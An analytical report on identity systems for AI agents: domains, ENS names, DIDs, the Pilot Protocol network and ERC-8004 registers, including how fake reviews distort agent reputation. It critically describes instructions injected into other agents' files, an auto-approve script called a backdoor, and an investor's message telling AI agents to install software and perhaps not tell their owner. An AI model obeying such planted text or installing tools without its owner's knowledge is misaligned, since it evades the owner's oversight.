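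The court can also demand the registrar's records. A fraudster may have given a false postal address, but the payment may still lead to a real person.

If the name is goodtranslations.eth, the court must find someone who can obey its order. If it knows who has the key, it can order that person to erase the name's records and punish a refusal. Otherwise, the ENS voters can't carry out the order, except perhaps by refusing a renewal that may be ten years away. Companies that run wallets and lookup services can hide the name or attach a warning, but this protects only their own users.

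The agent's DID may survive as well. An order against the domain also disables a did:web identifier, and if the DID is on a ledger with a known operator, the court at least has someone to address. A did:key identifier cannot be disabled, so customers' software will go on accepting the agent's signatures. In every case, including the .com one, the agent keeps running and can pick a new name, so the court would still need to reach its server or its money.

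Some engineers regard the power that helps the court here as a defect. Finch (2012) objected that the properties in Zooko's triangle aren't independent, since a centralised system can't be fully secure. A central authority can take back or reassign a name, which amounts to an attack on the link between the name and its holder. The complaint is fair when a registrant loses a name to a mistaken or oppressive order. It would not persuade the customers who paid for translations, and when nobody knows who owns the agent, the registrar is the only party in this example who can reliably disable the name.

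The two DID columns in this comparison leave out did:web, which mostly follows the domain it rests on.

| | Domain such as .com | ENS name (.eth) | DID on a blockchain | did:key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may register | A person or legal entity | Anyone with a wallet, including an agent | Anyone with a key, if the ledger is open to all | Anyone, including an agent |
| Contact data | Name, postal address, email and phone, usually hidden from the public | None | None | None |
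| Cost | About $9 a year for a .com at Cloudflare | From about $5 a year, plus a transaction fee | Usually a transaction fee | Free |
| Expiry | At the end of the paid term | At the end of the paid term, plus 90 days | Usually none | None |
| Transfer | Through the registrar, with 60-day locks | Immediate and final | The controller enters the new holder's key, if the method allows | Only by handing over the secret key, which the old holder may have copied |
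| Lost password or key | The registrar can restore access after checking identity | No recovery unless the owner arranged a backup | Possible if the method provides for it | No recovery |
| Cancellation | By registrar, registry, trademark panel or court order | By nobody during the paid term, though the owner can erase its records | By the controller, if the method allows | By nobody |

### Why would a stranger trust it?

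A customer who has never dealt with the translation agent learns almost nothing from a valid DID. In *AIP*, a proposed identity protocol for agents, Prakash (2026) objects that although a DID can certify itself, a stranger still needs an outside reason to trust it, which brings central authorities back in. The protocol uses domain-based identifiers for long-lived agents that organisations run, and bare keys for temporary helpers. This reverses the usual argument for agent-held keys, that they outlast accounts and domains.

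A domain name, like an identity held by an agent, is weak evidence that its owner can be trusted, since a fraudster can buy one for $9. But it does show that somebody has accepted ICANN's terms and could lose the name.

Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues address this with verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that one party makes about another. A translators' association might test the agent and sign a statement that the holder of this DID passed. The agent stores the statement and shows it to new customers. A customer's software first makes the agent prove that it controls the DID, then checks the association's signature against the public key in the association's DID document. The association doesn't have to take part in the check or know about it.

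The prototype had two organisations with two agents each. A newly launched agent started with a basic credential that proved little more than which organisation it belonged to. It showed this to the agent in its organisation that issued credentials, and received a fuller one describing its role or permissions. Agents from the two organisations then exchanged their fuller credentials over A2A, the protocol for connecting agents, before doing any business.

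This works only if the customer already knows the issuer and trusts its judgement. The trust does have to come from outside, as Prakash says, but it doesn't have to come from one central authority, because customers can choose which issuers to believe. An issuer can later withdraw its own credential but can't take away the agent's identifier or credentials that others have issued, whereas a registrar that suspends a domain disables everything that depends on it.

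The prototype gave weaker support for letting agents run these checks themselves. Ordinary software computed the signatures, but the language model chose each step, and Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues found limitations when the model alone controlled the procedure. They gave the model that role partly so that credentials could include claims in plain language, which fixed code can't interpret. Fixed code could still handle the signatures and the list of trusted issuers, leaving only those claims to the model. That would also make it harder for a dishonest agent to persuade the model to let it pass.

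An agent with no owner could collect any number of credentials for the quality of its translations, but it could not get the kind a16zcrypto wants, which names the person or company behind the agent.

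## How does a network give agents permanent addresses?

A DID document can list where an agent receives messages, but if that place is a laptop on a home network, the router will still block messages from unknown senders. Pilot Protocol is a live network that tries to solve this problem. It runs on top of the ordinary internet and gives each agent a number that stays the same when the machine behind it changes. *Pilot Protocol* (Teodor, 2026), an Internet-Draft from April, describes the design and is the companion to the problem statement on agents behind routers.

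Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and Pilot Protocol, the company behind this one, acknowledges that the draft doesn't represent IETF consensus. Internet-Drafts are valid for at most six months, and this one was due to expire on 8 October 2026.

### From installation to the first message

Suppose the translation agent runs on its owner's laptop at home and a customer's agent runs in an office. Each machine needs a background program, called a daemon, that handles the agent's traffic. When the laptop's daemon first starts, it sends a packet to a server called the beacon. The home router replaces the laptop's private address in the packet with its own public one, and the beacon replies with the address and port it saw. The daemon sends this address and port to the register, a central server, which gives the agent a number and stores it with the agent's public key, address and port.

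According to the draft, the register also issues the key pair. *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (Calin, 2026), a study of the same network, instead describes agents generating their own keys. The disagreement is odd because Calin and Teodor are the same person, Teodor-Ioan Calin, a co-founder of the company. The difference matters because an operator that generates secret keys could keep copies and sign as any agent.

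The agent keeps its number only if the daemon saves the keys to disk, which is optional. After a restart, the daemon presents the saved public key and the register restores the old number. The owner would presumably move the agent to a desktop computer by copying the saved keys to it.

Each Pilot address is a 48-bit number. The first 16 bits identify a network and the other 32 identify the agent within it, which leaves room for over four billion agents per network. All agents belong to network 0, the "backbone". In Pilot's notation, the address of agent 8,000 on the backbone is `0:0000.0000.1F40`, since 1F40 is 8,000 in hexadecimal (base 16).

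This notation doesn't match the design. A hexadecimal digit represents four bits, so the 32-bit agent number needs eight digits, but the draft uses twelve. In one of the draft's examples, `1:00A3.F291.0004`, the agent number needs 40 bits, so it doesn't fit. Calin's study uses the same letter for the first four digits as for the network number, so those digits may repeat the network number, but in this example they don't. Backbone numbers that begin with four zeros work under either reading.

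Pilot calls this number an address, but it works as an identifier because it stays the same when the agent moves. The register assigns numbers in sequence, so unlike a did:key identifier, the number has no mathematical link to the agent's key. The register is the only way to confirm which key belongs to agent 8,000.

An agent can also choose a readable name. The draft describes a nameserver that turns names into numbers, much as the DNS does, and lists it as finished. But Vulture Labs' *Pilot Protocol*, an instruction file for agents that the network's developer updated in the same week, describes the nameserver as "planned but not yet available". Without it, agents can look each other up by name only if they already trust each other.

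To establish trust, the customer's agent sends a request with a short reason, such as needing a contract translated. It doesn't yet know where the translation agent is, so the register forwards the request, which is signed to prevent forgery. The software approves the request automatically if each agent has asked for the other, or if both belong to the same private network. Otherwise, the translation agent's owner decides whether to approve it. The register records the approved pair, and either agent can later withdraw.

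In practice, there may be nobody deciding which requests to approve. Vulture Labs' instruction file includes a short script that approves every waiting request, then accepts and starts the tasks that other agents have sent. An owner who runs it unchanged removes the protection against strangers that Teodor's design was supposed to provide.

*Pilot Protocol* (2026), a page on ClawHub, the marketplace that distributes the file, includes an automated review of this script by the security service VirusTotal. According to the review, the script "effectively creates a remote-control backdoor", yet the page gives the file an overall pass. On another ClawHub page, all 64 malware scanners rate it clean. These results are compatible because a scanner that looks for known malware may not flag a script that simply approves everyone.

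Once trust is established, the customer's daemon can look up the translation agent's location, but the home router would still drop its packets. The beacon therefore signals both daemons to send each other a packet at the same time. Because each router has just sent a packet out, it treats the incoming one as a reply and lets it through. The agents can then communicate directly.

This trick, known as hole punching, fails with routers that use a different outside port for every destination. The beacon then relays all the traffic for agents behind these routers, which makes it a broker in the data path, although the product's launch listing in hunted.space's *Pilot Protocol* advertises a path without brokers.

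The daemons also encrypt what they send. Each generates a temporary key pair and gives the other its public key. Each then combines its own secret key with the other's public key, and both get the same secret number. An eavesdropper who saw only the public keys can't work out this number, from which the daemons derive the encryption key. An attacker who controls the connection could still pose as each agent to the other, so agents with saved keys should also use them to sign their temporary public keys. The receiver checks the signature against the permanent public key in the register.

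If the other daemon doesn't respond to the key exchange, the daemons fall back to plain text, even though Teodor elsewhere requires encryption for all traffic over the internet. An attacker who can block the exchange might therefore force the agents to communicate without encryption. The sender's number stays visible even when traffic is encrypted, so an observer can see which daemons are in contact.

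Connected agents can send each other jobs and build up a reputation, which Pilot calls a polo score. The formula in Vulture Labs' *Pilot Protocol Agent Skill*, a longer version of the instruction file, rewards processor time and promptness, not quality. A job that needs three minutes of computing adds up to 3 points to the worker's score and takes 1 from the requester's. Someone with two agents could have them swap such jobs, and each would gain up to 2 points per round. The translation agent's customers could therefore learn very little about its translations from a high score.

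### Who runs the register?

Vulture Labs, a San Francisco company, developed and operates the network. By July 2026, the company was presenting itself as Pilot Protocol. *Trei români au lansat un startup destinat agenților AI* (Zamfir, 2026) names five co-founders, including Calin and the chief executive, Răzvan Roman.

Teodor acknowledges how much the design relies on central servers. One register assigns the numbers, and a beacon gets traffic past routers. Teodor writes, "Full decentralization is a future goal, not a prerequisite." The company can refuse an agent by not issuing it a number. Changing an existing entry requires either the agent's signature or an administrator's token, and the token is enough to delete the agent from the register. Teodor sets out no grounds for deletion and no way to appeal, which leaves agents with less protection than the domain name system gives registrants.

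A deleted agent can still sign messages, but its number identifies it only within the register, so nobody could check that a signature belonged to agent 8,000. Every agent would be in this position if Vulture Labs closed, so the addresses last only as long as the company, or somebody who takes over its records, keeps the register running.

Teodor calls the register a "centralized trusted third party". Besides redirecting messages, an attacker who broke into it could give an agent's number to someone else, replace the agent's public key so that an impostor passes every check, or collect a list of registered agents. Calin's study claims that even the network's infrastructure can't read agents' messages. That is true only if the register gives out the right public keys, because an operator could substitute its own keys and insert itself between two agents as they set up a connection.

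The draft's protections include encrypted connections to the register, signed requests, backup copies and an audit log. They protect better against outsiders than against the company, which holds the administrator's token and keeps the log. The log is also a ring buffer, a fixed-size store in which new entries overwrite the oldest.

The register also depends on people to stay online. If the main copy fails, an operator has to restart a backup to replace it, and until then no agent can register or change its entry. By default, daemons find the register through an ordinary domain name, so a registrar that suspended the name could cut many of them off. An owner can point a daemon at a different register, but the draft describes no way for agents on separate registers to find each other.

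Vulture Labs' longer instruction file also allows an agent to replace its keys through an email address. This could save an identity after a theft, but whoever controls the inbox may also be able to take the identity over. The laptop's owner can still stop the daemon or delete the saved keys.

### A study of 626 agents

On 11 February 2026, Calin took a snapshot of the register, which listed 626 agents. According to the study, most were running OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, and had found, installed and joined Pilot without human intervention. Their messages were encrypted, so Calin worked from metadata, which consisted of who trusted whom, the labels agents chose for themselves, and the number of requests the register had handled.

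The agents had formed 1,567 trust links with one another, an average of about five each. These links connected 412 agents, directly or through other agents, in a single group, and another 66 had no links to any other agent. The best-connected agent had 39 links by the register's count, and the most common number of links was three.

Calin also measured clustering, which is how often two agents that both trust a third also trust each other. The score was 0.373 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.008 for a random network with the same number of agents and links. Another 401 agents had established trust with themselves, which has no practical effect.

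Calin compares the result to human society, where people also form tight circles around a few well-connected individuals. Calin acknowledges that 626 agents are too few to establish the exact mathematical pattern behind the hubs, and that a match with the typical size of human friendship circles may be a coincidence. Calin is much less careful about how the network came to exist, concluding that the agents formed it "without any human telling them to".

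### Did the agents join by themselves?

The snapshot can't show that most agents joined on their own. It records that an agent was in the register, but not what its owner had asked it to do, what it had read, or whether a person had typed the installation command. Calin says that people deployed a minority of the agents by hand for testing or research, and that these are "indistinguishable in the metadata" from the rest. The claim must therefore rest on other evidence, which the study doesn't identify. Calin's company also runs the network and benefits if people believe that agents choose it.

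Automatic set-up would explain several of the study's results at least as well as free choice. Calin suggests that the self-trust may come from scripts that connect each new agent to a list of agents, including itself. Agents with consecutive numbers also often trusted each other, which Calin compares to people befriending their neighbours. The same pattern would appear if someone launched ten agents from one script, or if an agent tried the numbers next to its own.

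Clustering doesn't require any choice either. Suppose every new agent automatically trusted the two that registered just before it. Most agents would end up with four partners, the two before and the two after, and three of the six possible pairs among those partners would trust each other. The clustering score would be about 0.5, higher than the one Calin measured. This rule alone can't explain the whole network, since it would produce neither hubs nor isolated agents, but it shows that a comparison with random links can't determine whether agents chose their partners or a script assigned them.

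Calin's explanation, that agents with many links attract more links, also fits the hubs poorly. That process usually favours early arrivals, but the ten best-connected agents all had numbers between 763 and 1,001, including 999, 1,000 and 1,001. The same person may well have been behind agents that registered one after another and all became hubs.

Two other findings reflect the software more than the agents' behaviour. Each daemon contacts the register every 30 seconds just to show that it is running, so even an idle one would make 238 requests in about two hours. Calin treats the total of 149,170 requests, about 238 per agent, as a sign of active participation, but the study doesn't give the period the count covers. All 626 agents were online, which Calin contrasts with the comings and goings of human networks. But Vulture Labs' instructions mention agents registering again after a timeout,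 which suggests that the register drops agents that go silent. If so, the study counted only those still running.

Pilot Protocol's *How Hundreds of Agents Autonomously Adopted Pilot* gives a fuller account. The company says that, beginning in mid-January 2026, OpenClaw agents searched ClawHub for tools they lacked, found Pilot's instruction file, installed the software and asked other agents for trust. Even in this account, the agents had assignments. In the company's example, somebody has told an agent to coordinate with other agents on a dataset, so the agent looks for a networking tool and chooses one itself.

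The company's story also conflicts with the study. It gives the clustering score as 0.47, apparently by confusing it with the finding that clustering was 47 times higher than chance. It says agents trusted themselves in order to test their connections, but Calin found the reason unclear. It says the clusters formed because agents picked partners with useful abilities, but Calin grouped agents by their labels and left the question of whether similar agents trust each other for future work. The study's second-largest group is wellness and lifestyle, with labels such as recipes and meditation, which the story replaces with technical specialities.

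The April 2026 version of the file contains set-up commands in order, a routine for the agent to repeat every five minutes, and a request to recommend Pilot to other bots, although the company says that "No human wrote onboarding instructions." This version is later than Calin's data, so the agents in the study may have read a different one. ClawHub dates the listing to 8 February, only three days before the snapshot, but the company had probably published an earlier listing under a slightly different name.

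By May 2026, Pilot's software also included a component that looks for other agent programs on the same machine, such as Claude Code, and writes Pilot's instructions into their files (Pilot Protocol's *skillinject*, 2026). The component rechecks those files every 15 minutes and is on by default. The company says the added text is meant to make "pilot first" the default, because agents tend to use the tools they come with. It describes this as a strong nudge, says the text leaves each decision to the agent, and lets owners turn the component off.

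Pilot Protocol announced in July 2026 that most agents stop turning to Google first within an hour of joining, and that about 70% report starting their tasks with Pilot. These figures don't show whether agents find the network useful, because an agent that has just been told to try Pilot first would behave this way regardless.

In the same announcement, Roman said, "We never marketed Pilot to anyone." But Calin had put the product on Product Hunt, a website for product launches, and another co-founder had promoted it to programmers in an article (Amelin, in *The Protocol That Could Be TCP/IP for AI Agents*). The lead investor, Version One Ventures, ended its funding announcement with a message to any AI agents reading it, which included the installation command and the advice, "Tell your owner about us afterward. Or don't."

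Agents sometimes install software that nobody chose for them. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* describes researchers who found that some files websites publish for AI models pointed to software packages or domain names nobody had registered. The researchers registered a few of these names and put harmless test packages behind them. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company had run one, and a few dozen more followed. The researchers traced installations to coding agents including Claude and Codex. This makes the company's story possible, although following a pointer in a file is much simpler than comparing networks and deciding to join one.

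Recruitment that appears to come from agents can also be designed by a human. VirusTotal (2026) analysed another OpenClaw add-on, whose author presented it as a "collective consciousness" for agents. Its instructions told each agent to recruit others, and the software counted the recruits. Someone who saw only the growing membership might have thought the agents were spreading it by choice.

According to Fortune (2026), the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people were behind the agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, an average of 88 agents each. Moltbook could not check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. Wiz could count the people because it had access to Moltbook's database. No outsider has published a comparable examination of Pilot's register. The records that would show what led each agent to install Pilot's software are on the agents' own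 machines, in logs of what each agent had read and what its owner had asked for just before the installation.

### From 626 to 250,000

The company's figures have grown quickly. Pilot Protocol's *Pilot MCP*, an undated description of one of its tools, lists 190,000 nodes. The July announcement gives roughly 250,000 agents, two billion requests a day, and a gain of 16,000 agents in one 24-hour period. Zamfir attributes the 250,000 to Roman, and Beyatte's *The Web Was Built for Us. The Machines Want Their Own* (2026) gives the same number, but neither reports checking it.

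Two billion requests a day among 250,000 agents is 8,000 per agent. If daemons still contact the register every 30 seconds, 2,880 of those are routine check-ins from machines that may be doing nothing else. By mid-May, ClawHub had counted only 2,111 downloads and 80 installations of Pilot's instruction file. These figures may leave out the earlier listing, and agents can also install the software from the company's website, so they don't disprove the total of 250,000 agents. But they suggest that most agents didn't arrive through the marketplace search the company describes.

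The company also says that most of these agents joined without their owners' knowledge, but it doesn't explain how it found out. If it is right, the agents do have owners, who could stop them if they knew. The total counts entries in the register, and the draft's registration procedure doesn't check that an AI agent is behind each one or prevent one person from creating thousands.

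## How do agents register on a blockchain, and can the records be trusted?

A blockchain register should avoid Pilot's dependence on one company, because no single company keeps it and a public program controls who can change each entry. The main attempt at one is ERC-8004 ("Trustless Agents"), the proposed standard that ENS recommends for carrying an agent's reputation between marketplaces.

People at MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed the ERC-8004 standard in August 2025, according to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide from the blockchain company Alchemy. The standard is still a draft, but its registers have been running on Ethereum since January 2026, and more than twenty blockchains now have copies of them.

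Ethereum's *ERC-8004* specification describes an identity register that lists agents, a reputation register that stores reviews of them, and a validation register for independent checks of their work. Only the identity and reputation registers have launched outside test networks.

### Registering the translation agent

The translation agent's owner registers it by sending a transaction from a wallet to the identity register. The register creates a token with the next free number and assigns it to that wallet. The token is an NFT, the type people use for digital collectibles, so one account holds it at a time and can transfer it to another. The agent's full identifier combines the blockchain, the register and the token number, as in "agent 4,205 on Base".

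The token points to a registration file, which gives the agent's name, a description and a list of services with their addresses. A service might be a website or a contact point for A2A or MCP, and the file can also list ENS names and DIDs. The owner updates the file whenever the agent moves to a new address. The file may be stored in the blockchain record or on an ordinary website. If that website closes, the token still exists, but the file it points to is no longer available there.

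An earlier draft by De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), also titled *ERC-8004*, identified agents by a domain name and a blockchain account. In the *ERC-8004* thread on Ethereum Magicians, a developers' forum, someone objected that anybody could cheaply register popular domains first and shut out their real owners. Numbered tokens avoid that problem, but customers can't tell from a number who is behind the agent.

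The register doesn't check that an AI agent exists either. Another participant in the *ERC-8004* discussion complained that it really lists service addresses, some of which might belong to agents. Ethereum concedes that the system can't guarantee that the services listed in a file work or are safe.

RNWY, a website that tracks registered agents, describes the identity register as upgradeable, so the people who control its upgrades could still replace its code. ENS locked its equivalent program to prevent this.

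### The token holder and the working key

Whoever holds the token can edit the registration file, appoint others to manage it, or transfer the token. The agent's payment wallet is initially the holder's account. The holder can change it to a separate account with its own key, but only with a signature from that account.

Quicknode (2026), a blockchain infrastructure company, explains why there are two keys. The holder's key should be kept somewhere safe and inconvenient to reach, while the agent needs a working key at hand to sign things all day. Customers check the agent's signatures against the working key. If a thief steals it, the holder can replace it without losing the agent's number or reviews.

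ERC-8004 calls the token holder the agent's "owner", but the holder may not be anyone who could answer for the agent. It can be a person's wallet or a smart contract. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found one contract belonging to the agent platform Olas that held 605 tokens, and another, from UniAgent, that held 1,243. The holder can also be an intermediary such as Brickken, which is by default the registered owner of agents it signs up for customers. Customers must ask for the token if they want it (Brickken, *x402 agent transfer ownership*).

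The translation agent could also hold its own token by sending the registration from a wallet whose key it uses. The entry would look the same as if a person had sent it, because the register records only an account. A customer can't tell from the entry whether a human also has the key.

### Selling an agent with its reviews

Suppose the translation agent has earned 200 good reviews and its owner sells the token. The register clears the payment wallet, so the seller's working key loses its authority and the buyer has to approve a new wallet. The reviews stay with the agent's number, even if the buyer then edits the file to point to a completely different program.

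In the *ERC-8004* thread, a developer who had written an earlier Ethereum token standard asked what an agent's record would be worth to someone who bought the agent, even if its program stayed the same. In the developer's example, somebody buys a trading agent that has earned 200% and a perfect score, but the market turns and the agent then makes 20% or loses money. A translation agent's past work is a better guide to its future work than a trading agent's results from a lucky year, but only while the translation agent uses the same model.

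Customers can look for signs that an agent was sold, because the blockchain records every transfer of its token. RNWY's *Agent8* page describes an agent with about 1,200 reviews whose token had been transferred six times since February 2026. The history doesn't show whether anyone sold the token or one person moved it between their own wallets.

Some sales leave no trace in that history. *ERC-8217*, a proposed addition to Ethereum, would tie an agent to another token, such as a digital artwork. Whoever bought the artwork would control the agent, but the agent's own ownership record would not change. A seller can also hand over the secret key or sell the company that has it.

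Reviews stay with a token when it changes hands, but they don't carry over when an agent registers on another blockchain. An agent with bad reviews on Base can register on Arbitrum with none. Xiong and colleagues found that only 629 agents, 0.4% of those they studied, listed registrations on more than one live blockchain. For the 159 agents with reviews on both Base and BNB Smart Chain (BSC), scores on the two chains had a correlation of only 0.05. ERC-8004 therefore doesn't yet provide the portable reputation that ENS wanted from it.

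*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposed add-on, would link an agent's entries on different blockchains and keep its penalties on file even if it later dropped a link. But an agent with a bad record would have little reason to link its entries.

### Mostly empty entries

Xiong and colleagues downloaded the registration files and collected every registration and review on Ethereum, BSC and Base from the launch of the registers until 13 May 2026. By then, the three blockchains had 173,473 registered agents.

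| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No file address | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Registered in batches | 48.3% | Under 0.1% | 7.8% |
| Held by the top 1% of wallets | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |

On Ethereum, more than half of the tokens pointed to no file, so a customer who looked one up would find only a number and an account. On BSC, over 80% of agents had a valid file, but few of those files listed a service that a customer could use. Altogether, roughly 12,000 of the 173,473 agents had a valid file that listed a service.

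Even that number may overstate how many agents were working, since a file can list a service that no longer responds. The researchers counted a file as valid only if it contained the standard's exact type label, which might exclude working agents with mislabeled files. But including files with the wrong label raises the shares that list a service only to 3.5% on Ethereum, 5.2% on BSC and 15.9% on Base.

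An entry that has been empty for months will probably stay empty. Among the agents that got a file after registering, more than 80% on each blockchain got it within a day. Some empty entries could still be reservations for agents that people intend to launch later.

The descriptions are also repetitive. Of the about 98,700 agents with usable descriptions, 77% had one of the 50 most common texts. One phrase about an "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent" appeared on 49,187 entries, almost all on BSC. On Ethereum, only 15.7% of usable descriptions described a concrete function.

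Xiong and colleagues classified 0.9% of all registrations as "genuine", meaning that the file was fairly complete and someone had maintained the entry after setting it up. This measure excludes good agents whose entries never needed changing. The number of agents with a listed service better indicates how many a customer might be able to use.

Other counts also suggest that few registered agents are in use. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, an analysis posted on an Ethereum research forum, classed about 95% of some 34,000 agents as inactive. In *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy*, Mafrur and Khusumanegara (2026) called early adoption on Ethereum "registration-heavy but operationally shallow". Registrations have since grown quickly. In *AgentValve*, Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026) put the number of agent identities on blockchain markets at more than 550,000 by October 2026.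 Nobody has published a comparable check of how many of those are in use.

### Who is registering them?

On Ethereum, 446 transactions created almost half of the agents, and the largest created 182. The top 1% of wallets held more than half of the agents on both Ethereum and Base.

Platforms explain part of this concentration. An account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 tokens on Base and passed on 6,909 of them, each to a different address. Execution Market, another platform, sent 125 of its 194 tokens to 40 addresses. Someone who counted owners on the day of registration would have mistaken each platform for a single large operator. But Xiong and colleagues could link only 5.6% of all registrations to platforms, and the largest recipients they examined on Ethereum and BSC, with 2,500 and 3,200 tokens respectively, remain unidentified.

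Ownership on BSC is spread much more evenly across wallets, but that doesn't mean more people are involved, because one person can open any number of wallets. Nobody can tell from the register whether the 49,187 trading agents with the same description belong to thousands of people who used the same popular tool or to a few people with thousands of wallets each.

### Scores that can't be averaged

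After buying a translation, a customer can review the agent by sending the reputation register a number and up to two tags, which are labels showing what the number measures. The customer can also attach a file with details such as proof of payment. Reviewers can withdraw a review, which marks it as withdrawn but doesn't delete it.

The number in a review has no fixed meaning, because developers choose their own tags. The specification's examples include star ratings, response times in milliseconds and revenue in dollars. On Base, Xiong and colleagues found 764 reviews with values above 100, and 730 of them recorded revenue. A customer who averaged an agent's reviews could therefore be mixing dollar amounts with star ratings.

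Choosing a single tag doesn't solve the problem. On Ethereum, some people who used the tag "review" scored agents out of 5 and others out of 100. If two happy customers give the translation agent 4 out of 5 and 86 out of 100, its average is 45, which makes it look mediocre. The researchers also found 2,946 reviews on Base with the tag "trade", all with a score of zero.

Reviewers rarely provide evidence that they have dealt with the agent. On each of the three blockchains, at least 98.7% of reviews included neither a proof of payment nor a reference to a task. In a typical example from February, recorded in Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026), a reviewer gave agent 1380 on Base a score of 100 and commented that its "interoperability fosters safer cross-contract collaboration". Another Quicknode page shows a second score of 100 for the same agent that day, with praise for its "governance features",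 but neither comment describes anything the agent did for the reviewer.

The reviewers might have paid without proving it, so Xiong and colleagues searched the payment records on Base. Only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made a payment of the type that x402 uses, to any recipient. The public records can't confirm the other reviewers' reviews, but this doesn't prove that those reviews are invented, because some of the reviewers may have used a free service or paid another way.

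### One review against 1,552

The reputation register can calculate an agent's average score from its reviews. Suppose an agent has n reviews with an average of m, and someone wants to move the average to t with one more review of value v. The new average is the old total plus v, divided by the new number of reviews:

(nm + v) / (n + 1) = t

Solving for v gives:

v = (n + 1)t − nm

The agent with the most reviews in the study had 1,552, with an average of 99.9. An attacker could bring that average to zero with a single review of −1,552 × 99.9, or about −155,000. The register accepts such a review because it allows values up to 10 to the power of 38 in either direction. Adding honest reviews gives little protection, since the value needed grows only in proportion to their number.

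An autumn 2025 version of the specification would have blocked this attack. It limited scores to between 0 and 100 and required customers to get an agent's signed permission before reviewing it. The registers now in use have neither rule. Developers in the *ERC-8004* thread had argued for dropping the permission rule because it didn't stop fake reviews and would only discourage real ones. A dishonest agent could indeed approve its own fake customers and refuse unhappy ones. But the rule would have protected an honest agent from strangers who wanted to ruin its score.

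Customers' software can easily ignore a review of −155,000. If scores are limited to 100, an attacker who wants to raise an average has to send several reviews instead of one. Raising the average of n reviews from m to t takes n(t − m) / (100 − t) perfect scores, rounded up. For example, an agent with ten reviews averaging 80 needs ten perfect scores to reach 90.

Most agents have so few reviews that the limit barely matters. Xiong and colleagues calculated that the median agent needs one perfect score to reach an average of 90, and that 68% to 88% of agents, depending on the blockchain, need five or fewer. The only cost is the transaction fee, and the median cost of pushing an agent past 90 was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base.

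On Base, the researchers found that the median agent with traceable x402 payments had received $0.70 in total, about 259 times the cost of the attack. The ratio is large mainly because the attack is cheap, and $0.70 gives an attacker little incentive. False reviews would matter much more if customers began trusting agents with large sums because of these scores. The study doesn't establish whether false reviews have cost anyone money.

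### Who paid for the reviewers' wallets?

The account that owns an agent can't review it, and neither can accounts the owner has appointed to manage it. But the owner can get around this rule by posting a review from a new wallet. Creating many false identities that pose as independent parties is called a Sybil attack, and here each false customer costs little more than the transaction fees.

Xiong and colleagues looked for these false customers by finding the account that first sent money to each reviewer's wallet. A new wallet normally can't send a review until someone gives it some of the blockchain's currency to pay the fee. If account A first funded B, and B first funded C, the researchers put B and C in the same group. They combined groups across the three blockchains when the same account had funded reviewers on more than one, and excluded cases where the first money came from a smart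 contract. They then flagged reviewers who shared an original funder with others.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Reviews from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no other reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The flagged percentages are better read as the share of reviewers who may not be independent than as a measure of fraud, because honest reviewers can share a funder. Two strangers might have withdrawn money from the same exchange, or a platform might have paid the first fees for its real customers.

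Their behaviour makes an innocent explanation harder to believe, at least for the largest groups. On BSC, one account had funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 reviews of 312 agents, about three quarters of all the reviews on that blockchain. Nearly three quarters of their scores were 70. On Ethereum, nine reviewers with the same funder wrote 90 reviews of only three agents, and 89% of the scores were 100.

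The method can also miss groups, because its main test excludes funding through smart contracts. On Base, the researchers found 80 wallets that one operator had funded this way. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 never did anything again.

False reviews didn't always favor the agents. On Ethereum, they clustered on agents that looked usable. Among agents with a valid file and a listed service, 81% had reviews from flagged reviewers. Where such agents also had other reviews, the flagged reviews raised the typical score by about 16 points. We would expect both patterns if people were promoting their own agents.

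On BSC, flagged reviews lowered the typical score by about 9 points, because a 70 lowers the score of an agent that everyone else rates highly. On Base, the flagged reviewers seem to have rated almost every agent, including thousands with no registration file. Nobody could have found those agents' services through the register, so the reviews probably came from scripts working through a list. Xiong and colleagues don't establish what the people behind the reviews hoped to gain.

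### Can customers filter out the false reviews?

The ERC-8004 specification warns that the raw average of reviews is open to Sybil attacks unless customers choose whose reviews to count, and the register won't calculate an average without a list of reviewers. Ethereum expects other services to assess the reviewers. In its view, the standard contributes by making all the reviews public in one format. Singh defends the standard similarly, saying it was meant to move this information out of private databases and into a shared public one.

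Xiong and colleagues, who showed the designers their findings before publication, reply that the services to assess reviewers don't exist yet. Filtering by tag fails because people use the same tag for different scales. An outside service that calculates its own scores still has to use reviews that are cheap to fake and rarely come with evidence. Helixa, one such service, already ignores the register's average and publishes its own score for agents on Base, but this helps only the customers who use it.

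Filtering works for a customer who already knows some honest reviewers. If a translators' association reviews agents from a published account, the customer can count only its reviews and ignore 80 wallets that appeared last week. But this customer already relies on the association's judgement, much as they would with a signed credential. Customers who know no reviewers have no list to supply, and they are the people ERC-8004 was supposed to help deal with strangers.

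SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* recommends that agents review one another from their registered wallets, so that customers can see each reviewer's name and profile. This makes an honest reviewer easier to recognise, but anyone can also register a fake reviewer.

Singh recommends counting only reviews that come with a payment receipt, but the evidence from Base is discouraging. Flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the 770 reviews there that cited a payment, the same share as among reviews with no evidence. Of the 770 reviews, 669 cited a real transaction, but almost all of that money went into one shared holding account, so the researchers couldn't tell which agent eventually received it. Even a receipt that names the agent would prove little if one person controls both the reviewer and the agent, because that person gets back everything except the fees.

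Xiong and colleagues propose changing the standard so that each tag has a fixed scale and the register uses a median or a similar measure that one extreme value can't shift. The register would also limit each reviewer's influence, because one reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.

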